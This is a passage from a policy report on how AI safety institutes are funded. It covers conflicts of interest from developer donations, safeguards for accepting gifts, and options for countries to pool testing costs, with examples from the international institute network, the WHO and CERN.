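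*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials funded jointly by industry and others (80 per cent). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high with industry funding alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4).

The study found a similar gap for industry authorship. Of 329 trials with at least one author from industry, 301 favoured the sponsor, compared with 63 of 80 trials without one. The two gaps may partly reflect the same trials, but the authorship gap is a reason for caution about testers seconded from industry.

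Companies might get favourable results without distorting anything, because they prefer to pay for large trials of treatments that already look promising. *Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis* cites a sample from orthopaedic journals in which about 85 per cent of industry-funded trials had favourable results, and this preference could help explain that figure.

It is a less convincing explanation for a gap between a study's data and its conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found such a gap. Conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and 21 of 28 others, yet the studies without industry money had measured larger benefits. The difference in conclusions could be chance, since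 the confidence interval for the ratio of the two proportions ran from 0.99 to 1.60. But earlier research cited in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies.

For an AI safety institute, this suggests checking a report's summary as closely as its scores. But the medical percentages don't apply to institutes, because a drug company may design the trial and employ some of the authors, while a developer that pays into a research fund has no such role in the institute's tests.

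### Unfavourable findings about donors

Britain's institute has continued to publish unwelcome results about companies that support its fund. Anthropic was one of the fund's first backers. In April 2026, the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The same article, published three months after OpenAI's grant, reported that the institute's specialists had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

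The chatbot case is better evidence of independence than the Mythos one, because a report that the safeguards failed does not promote the model. A developer may not mind much if a report says its model is very good at hacking, since that also advertises how powerful the model is.

These cases show that gifts to the fund have not silenced the institute. They can't show whether it dropped a test or toned down a paragraph, because outsiders don't see what it left unpublished. The institute would lose little if the fund's donors withdrew. OpenAI's £5.6 million is a single payment equal to about 8 per cent of the institute's annual budget, and it goes to outside researchers. A small institute that used a company's money to pay its own staff would be under much more pressure.

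A better check would compare how quickly and fully the institute reports on donors' models and on those from other companies, such as Google, which is not among the fund's listed backers. With only a few models a year from each company, it would take several years to detect anything but a large difference.

### Safeguards for accepting gifts

Pooling combines money from several donors so that no award or salary depends on a single one. It works only if the donors give up the right to choose projects, which the Alignment Project's backers have not fully done. The donors also need to have different interests, because if three AI developers supply all the money, they may well all want gentler tests.

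If Norland capped each donor's contribution at 10 per cent of the institute's budget, three developers could still supply 30 per cent, so it should also cap the total from companies that the institute assesses. The rule has to specify which budget it refers to. OpenAI's grant, for example, is below 10 per cent of the British institute's yearly budget but more than 20 per cent of the Alignment Project's.

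If an institute separates testers from fundraisers, nobody who negotiates a gift also runs a test or edits the report. But both groups usually answer to the same director, so it would be better for a research council or an independent trust to hold the money. Ministers can have the same conflict of interest. The British government runs the AI Security Institute and has welcomed up to £200 million of help for the Biosecurity Lab from two companies whose models the institute tests.

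Publication rules protect against pressure at the end of a test. Before testing starts, the institute and the company can agree in writing on a publication date. The company could have two weeks to correct errors and ask the institute to withhold dangerous details, but no veto. The institute could also keep a public list of the tests it has begun, as medical researchers do with trials, so that people would notice a missing report. It would sometimes have to list a secret model under a code name until release.

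The cheapest safeguard is for the institute to disclose who gave each gift, what form it took, when it expires, any conditions attached and how it was valued. Readers can then judge the institute's reports more sceptically, but disclosure doesn't make the institute less dependent on the donor.

### When the gift is larger than the budget

Norland's offer of 12 million crowns in credits is a hard test of these rules because it is worth more than the institute's annual budget and comes from a company the institute must assess.

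Pooling computing credits doesn't hide their source, because each developer's credits work only on its own models. Keeping negotiators separate from testers is also difficult in a small institute, where the director may be the only person senior enough to negotiate with the developer. The finance ministry could negotiate instead, but the testers would still see when the credits expire.

Whether the offer exceeds a cap of 10 per cent of the institute's budget, or 0.9 million crowns a year, depends on how the institute values the credits. They are worth 6 million a year at list price, far above the cap, but only 0.4 million if the institute counts just the cash it saves. A better measure of dependence than either figure is what the institute would have to pay to continue the same work if the credits stopped. That would be 2.4 million crowns a year, more than a quarter of the budget, once its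 researchers had built experiments around the credits.

A publication rule would still work if the contract barred the developer from withdrawing the credits during the two years, whatever the institute reported. But the developer could refuse to renew them, so towards the end of the second year the director would have to weigh each critical report against the risk of losing 2.4 million crowns of work.

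The institute should probably accept only the 0.4 million a year it needs to test the developer's two models, and ask every other developer for free use on the same terms. The finance ministry could promise to replace that sum if a company withdrew it. This guarantee would cost nothing in most years and remove most of the financial threat, but it could not replace access to an unreleased model.

The developer could offer the remaining credits to Norland's universities through a research council that chose the projects. The institute would go without 2 million crowns' worth of experiments a year, a significant loss for a small body. But those experiments would have taken its researchers' time and tied more of its work to one company's products.

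### What foundations can and can't sustain

A foundation with no stake in a developer avoids this conflict, since it can give cash and has no model to sell. But some philanthropic money comes from people who have invested in AI. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged close links between a UN panel on AI and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute should ask where a foundation's wealth comes from and apply the same disclosure rules to it as to a company.

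Foundations also have their own priorities. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks may pay for alignment research or biosecurity, but not for checking a Kenyan tax service or an Australian benefits portal. The British government intends to attract philanthropic money to the Biosecurity Lab, whose subject is likely to appeal to such donors. An institute that chooses its work to fit the available grants could slowly move away from the tasks its country needs most.

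A finance ministry may also treat a gift as a reason to cut its own contribution. If a foundation gives Norland's institute 1 million crowns and the ministry then cuts 1 million from the institute's budget, the foundation has in effect paid for something other than AI safety. The foundation could prevent this by making its grant conditional on stable public funding. American law sets a similar condition on the fees that drug companies pay their regulator.

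Foundation grants normally end after a few years, so they suit one-time costs, such as building a secure room or writing a set of test questions in Swahili. They can support permanent posts only if someone agrees at the start to take over the funding. If a foundation pays 1 million crowns a year for five specialists in Norland and stops after three years, the institute has to find the whole million at once or lose all five. If the foundation instead pays 1 million in the first year, two-thirds of a million in the second and one-third in the third, the government takes over the cost in steps. The foundation spends 2 million instead of 3 million, and the specialists know from the start who will pay them in year four.

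## Sharing the cost between countries

If ten countries each write their own test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, they pay ten times for much the same thing. Governments can avoid some of this duplication through four arrangements:

- In an exchange of results, each country runs the tests it chooses and sends its findings to the others.
- In a division of labour, each country specialises in one field and relies on its partners for the rest.
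- In a jointly funded body, members pay into one budget, and one staff works for all of them.
- With aid, a richer country pays for staff, training or computing in a poorer one.

Countries can divide the work without a common budget, but they then depend on each other. Suppose Norland and three neighbours each want teams for biology, cyberattacks, AI agents and ways around a model's safeguards, at 1 million crowns per team. Each country would pay 4 million to run all four teams alone. If each ran one team and spent 0.3 million on people who could check and use the other teams' results, it would pay 1.3 million. But if the neighbour with the biology team pulled out, the other three countries would have no biologists until they had recruited and vetted their own, which takes about nine months.

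### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly exchanges methods and results. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in 2024. According to the UK government, it took its present name in December 2025, when the UK became its coordinator.

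The announcement doesn't mention a secretariat or a common budget, and neither does the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Each member apparently pays for its own staff, computing and travel. The network holds its meetings alongside large AI conferences, which many of its experts would probably attend anyway.

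CSIS expected in 2024 that members would save money by coordinating their research, but warned that cooperation also takes staff time and possibly money. An institute with 25 people has less time to spare for this than one with 100.

By the Seoul meeting, members had completed their first guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a test, set up the model, score the answers and keep records. The network (NAAIMES, 2026) expects governments outside its membership to need such evaluators too. Those governments can read the guide without joining or paying.

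### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint testing exercises. Members tried out joint testing in November 2024 on a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. Singapore, Japan and the UK then led a larger exercise on language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes that exercise.

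Members tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and both people and an AI model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's safeguards work in Swahili, and an institute without Swahili speakers can't easily check.

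The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). As in the earlier exercises, the main aim was to improve testing methods.

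The published lists of participants for the two 2025 exercises don't include the US. But the American institute hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that December, and NIST (2026) promised that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Smaller members can probably count on American help with methods that suit American companies and agencies, but not with much else.

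### What a small member gives and receives

Australia joined both 2025 exercises before it had an institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits researchers at Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO. Australia also led a research agenda on AI-generated content with Canada. For the Seoul meeting, Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI products instead of the model alone, and France's institute wrote about what to do first when money is short. It advised starting with the decision a test will inform, running a few light tests, and testing in more depth only if the results are worrying.

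A country can contribute to a joint exercise cheaply. The language exercise used 6,000 prompts in ten languages, or about 600 per language, and two models answered each prompt. If a person needs five minutes to grade an answer, grading the 1,200 answers in one language takes about 100 hours, or less than three weeks of one person's work. Translation and computing add to the cost, but the total is still much less than the cost of an institute.

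In return, a small member gets tested methods, contacts in other institutes and a say in what the network studies next. Each institute still has to negotiate its own access to unreleased models with the developers.

### Kenya

Kenya has the smallest economy of the ten members. It contributed to both 2025 exercises, and Swahili is one of its two official languages. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources does not list Kenya among those at the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, held when the third exercise was published. One apparent absence is weak evidence of a funding problem, but travel costs are an obvious obstacle for a country without a dedicated budget.

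Two years after joining the network, Kenya has no publicly known AI safety institute with its own funding. It is also unclear who paid for the Kenyan testers' time. Germany's development agency helped Kenya write its 2025 national AI strategy, but that help did not cover testing. At the network's first meeting, the US set aside $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for work on safe AI in partner countries. The Trump administration closed the agency the following year.

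Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other countries often set up similar institutes with British help. Advice and free software are useful to Kenya, but they don't cover the salaries of the staff needed to use them.

A grant of US$150,000 a year could do that. It would cover three testers at US$40,000 each and US$30,000 for computing and travel, and would equal about 0.2 per cent of the British institute's planned annual budget. The donor would learn how models behave in a language its own staff can't test. Kenya would still need to take over the salaries eventually, or the team would close when the donor stopped funding it.

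Foundations are another possible source of funding. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about US$10 million in 2026 for work on how middle powers (countries with some influence, but far less than the US or China) can make AI safer. Most grants were to be between US$100,000 and US$2 million, and one of the smaller ones could start a team like this.

### The EU AI Office as a shared service

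Small EU countries already have something close to a jointly funded institute in the EU's AI Office. It oversees the makers of general-purpose models on behalf of all 27 member states, so a country like Estonia doesn't have to negotiate with OpenAI by itself. The office also has legal powers that no Estonian institute could match.

Estonia produces about 0.2 per cent of the EU's national income. If the members had split the EU AI Office's initial €46.5 million by income, Estonia would have paid about €100,000, perhaps enough for one specialist. The EU took the money from existing budgets, so Estonia made no separate payment.

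Member states still have to pay for a lot themselves. The EU's AI Act requires each of them to appoint authorities that supervise AI products on its market, such as systems that rank job applicants or help decide who gets benefits, and to give those authorities enough staff and money. Member states can ask a panel of scientific experts for help, but may have to pay a fee. Estonia, for example, also needs people in the country to test services in Estonian and to respond when an AI agent breaks into a government website.

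Countries that share an institute also share its delays. CFG complained in 2024 that the AI Office had gone more than 104 days without hiring a chief scientist or a head for its safety unit, while the British institute had published a progress report after 81 days. A small member state can do little about a vacancy in Brussels. The delay was temporary, and the office has since run tests for the network.

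Kenya, Singapore and Australia can't simply copy this arrangement. The EU already had a common budget, a court and a large shared market when it created the office, whereas a new group of countries would have to build a shared institute without them.

### Dividing a bill by national income

A group of countries sharing costs could charge its members compulsory dues, known as assessed contributions. In the simplest version, a country with 2 per cent of the members' combined income pays 2 per cent of the budget, which would be US$1 million of a US$50 million budget.

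The table uses rounded national incomes for 2024 to apply this to nine countries that signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris in November 2026. They have not agreed to set up a pool.

| Country | Share of joint income | Payment towards US$50 million | Payment if Japan left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.6% | US$13.3 million | – |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | US$12.0 million | US$16.3 million |
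| France | 21.3% | US$10.6 million | US$14.5 million |
| Canada | 14.6% | US$7.3 million | US$10.0 million |
| Netherlands | 8.0% | US$4.0 million | US$5.4 million |
| Norway | 3.2% | US$1.6 million | US$2.2 million |
| Finland | 2.0% | US$1.0 million | US$1.4 million |
| Bahrain | 0.3% | US$0.2 million | US$0.2 million |
| Sierra Leone | 0.05% | US$0.02 million | US$0.03 million |

For US$1 million, Finland would get a share in an institute with five times the budget of the American one. But if Japan left, Finland and the others would have to pay 36 per cent more or cut the budget by more than a quarter.

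Capping the largest payments would make the pool less dependent on any one country, but smaller countries would pay more. If no country could pay more than 20 per cent of the pool, Japan, Britain, France and Canada would each pay US$10 million, and Finland's payment would rise to almost US$1.5 million.

The formula would work less well in the existing network. Kenya would owe only about US$95,000 a year, but the US would owe about US$23 million, more than twice what Congress gives CAISI. Congress seems very unlikely to agree to that, so a pool without the US is more realistic, though its members would have less influence over American developers.

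### The World Health Organization's experience

The World Health Organization (WHO) long relied on voluntary funding. In 2020 and 2021, assessed contributions supplied only about 16 per cent of its budget. Governments, foundations and other donors gave most of the rest, much of it earmarked for particular diseases or projects. The WHO could therefore have plenty of money for a programme that a donor favoured and too little for its ordinary work. A joint AI safety institute could easily have the same problem.

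In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages until they equalled half of the organisation's 2022–23 core budget, by 2030–31 at the latest. They approved a 20 per cent increase in 2023 and another in 2025.

The US, whose share of the WHO's assessed contributions was 22 per cent, left in January 2026 without paying its dues for the previous two years. The WHO cut its planned core budget for 2026–27 from US$5.3 billion to US$4.2 billion. The remaining members' assessed contributions should cover roughly a quarter of the smaller budget, which is more than the earlier 16 per cent but still well below half.

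Compulsory dues gave the WHO more money that it could spend as it needed, but they could not stop a large payer from leaving. An AI safety pool could prepare for such a departure by collecting dues in advance and building a reserve. In the example above, a reserve of US$25 million would replace Japan's payments for almost two years, long enough to find a new member or shrink the staff gradually.

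### A laboratory like CERN

Advocates of pooling often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a scientific precedent. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) points to its seven decades of shared research. CERN's members contribute roughly according to national income and share accelerators that none of the smaller ones could afford alone. Most of the physicists who use them work for universities in their own countries, so members keep their national expertise. CERN has also survived departures, including that of Spain, which left in 1969 and returned in 1983.

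People who want a "CERN for AI" don't agree on what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted many overlapping and competing descriptions into five concepts. The choice greatly affects the cost, because building frontier models takes billions of dollars, while an institute that only tests them could do a great deal with US$50 million a year.

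Governments could copy CERN's way of dividing costs to fund a testing institute, but this would not solve two problems that matter more than money. The institute would need private companies to give it access to their models, whereas CERN owns its accelerators. It would also have to keep some findings secret, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, while CERN's founding treaty requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work.

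### Whether countries could rely on a joint institute

Pooling saves money only if members can share the results, trust each other's tests and want answers to the same questions.

Countries can share methods and most scores. Canada's institute recommended being as open as possible while withholding dangerous biological and cyber data and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. But a health or defence ministry may need those details. If only the members of an intelligence alliance could read the full reports, Kenya and Singapore would pay for findings they couldn't see. A fairer pool would spend its common budget on work every member can read, and leave secret work to the countries that can share it.

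To trust each other's results, institutes need to test models in the same way. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10 per cent of attempts. An institute that gives it one attempt has a 10 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while one that gives it ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The two could publish opposite conclusions about the same model. The network's guide is useful because evaluators who follow it match settings such as the number of attempts, or at least report them.

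Countries' priorities overlap most on biology and cyberattacks, where the same model poses much the same danger everywhere, and least on local languages and public services. It therefore makes sense for countries to pool frontier tests for biological and cyberattack risks and to run the local tests themselves.

Developers may be the hardest to persuade. An access agreement with one institute doesn't oblige a company to let nine other governments see an unreleased model, and each additional government with access increases the risk of a leak. The American government can also block access, as it did for Britain's institute in September 2026. It lifted that block within weeks, after Britain's AI minister had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A joint institute might have more influence in such talks because its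 members form a larger market. But Business Standard reported that President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", and he might view a joint institute the same way.

A country that closed its own institute to pay for a joint one would also lose the people who can interpret the joint institute's reports. Norland's institute costs 9 million crowns a year, including six model tests. If Norland paid 1 million into a pool, kept ten specialists for 2 million and spent another 1 million on offices and local tests, it would spend 4 million in total, less than half its current budget, and still have people to advise ministers.

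Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, objected to concentrating expertise in one global body. He cited the response to the Morris worm, a program that disrupted much of the internet in 1988. Countries, companies and universities built their own emergency teams, and in 1990 they created a forum to connect them. He wanted AI evaluators to develop the same way, with common standards, accreditation (a formal check that an institute can handle sensitive models) and controlled access to models. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* also favoured institutes that act as "trusted nodes" in a network.

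The argument for a network of institutes is persuasive for local testing, since a researcher in Nairobi may well notice problems that one in California would miss. It is weaker on cost, because each institute would have its own fixed costs. Komaitis accepted that not every country needs a laboratory for frontier models, which would allow a few countries to share one.

### Who is proposing what

As of early December 2026, no group of governments had publicly committed money to a joint AI safety institute, although several had moved in that direction.

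The broadest appeal came from Finland and Norway in September. Leaders including those of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore asked in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea, but the leaders did not say who would pay. The call created no agency, and the US, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

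About 400 scientists proposed a narrower body in October. It would set rules for containing AI systems with advanced hacking skills and keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. A register would be much cheaper to run than a testing laboratory, and small countries would benefit from learning about incidents elsewhere.

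The nine governments in the table and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository for them. They also recognised that the existing network could help make results more comparable and accessible. The declaration doesn't specify a budget or host for the repository, but a small budget would be enough. Five staff at US$200,000 each would cost US$1 million a year, of which Finland would pay US$20,000 under the income formula. The repository may be the easiest shared expense to start with because its contents are public and developers don't have to provide any additional access.

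Regional plans are less developed. The African institute that researchers proposed in 2025 has no confirmed government funding. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations backed a regional AI safety network the same year, with Malaysia as its main promoter, but it is unclear how members would divide the cost.

Some experts also want a coalition of middle powers. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, experts and advisers discussed an authority separate from the US and China, possibly led by Canada, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. One adviser doubted that Canada had much influence alone, saying that "nothing would happen" if its prime minister called for a pause in AI development. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027,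 should take the lead.

Two or three countries could begin sooner than a large coalition. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026), ministers promised in March to explore joint work on computing, frontier models and AI safety. If the two countries paid for a shared testing team in proportion to national income, Canada would provide about 82 per cent of the money and Norway 18 per cent. Norway would get most of the benefit of a second institute for that share, but would probably have to let Canada choose most of the tests.
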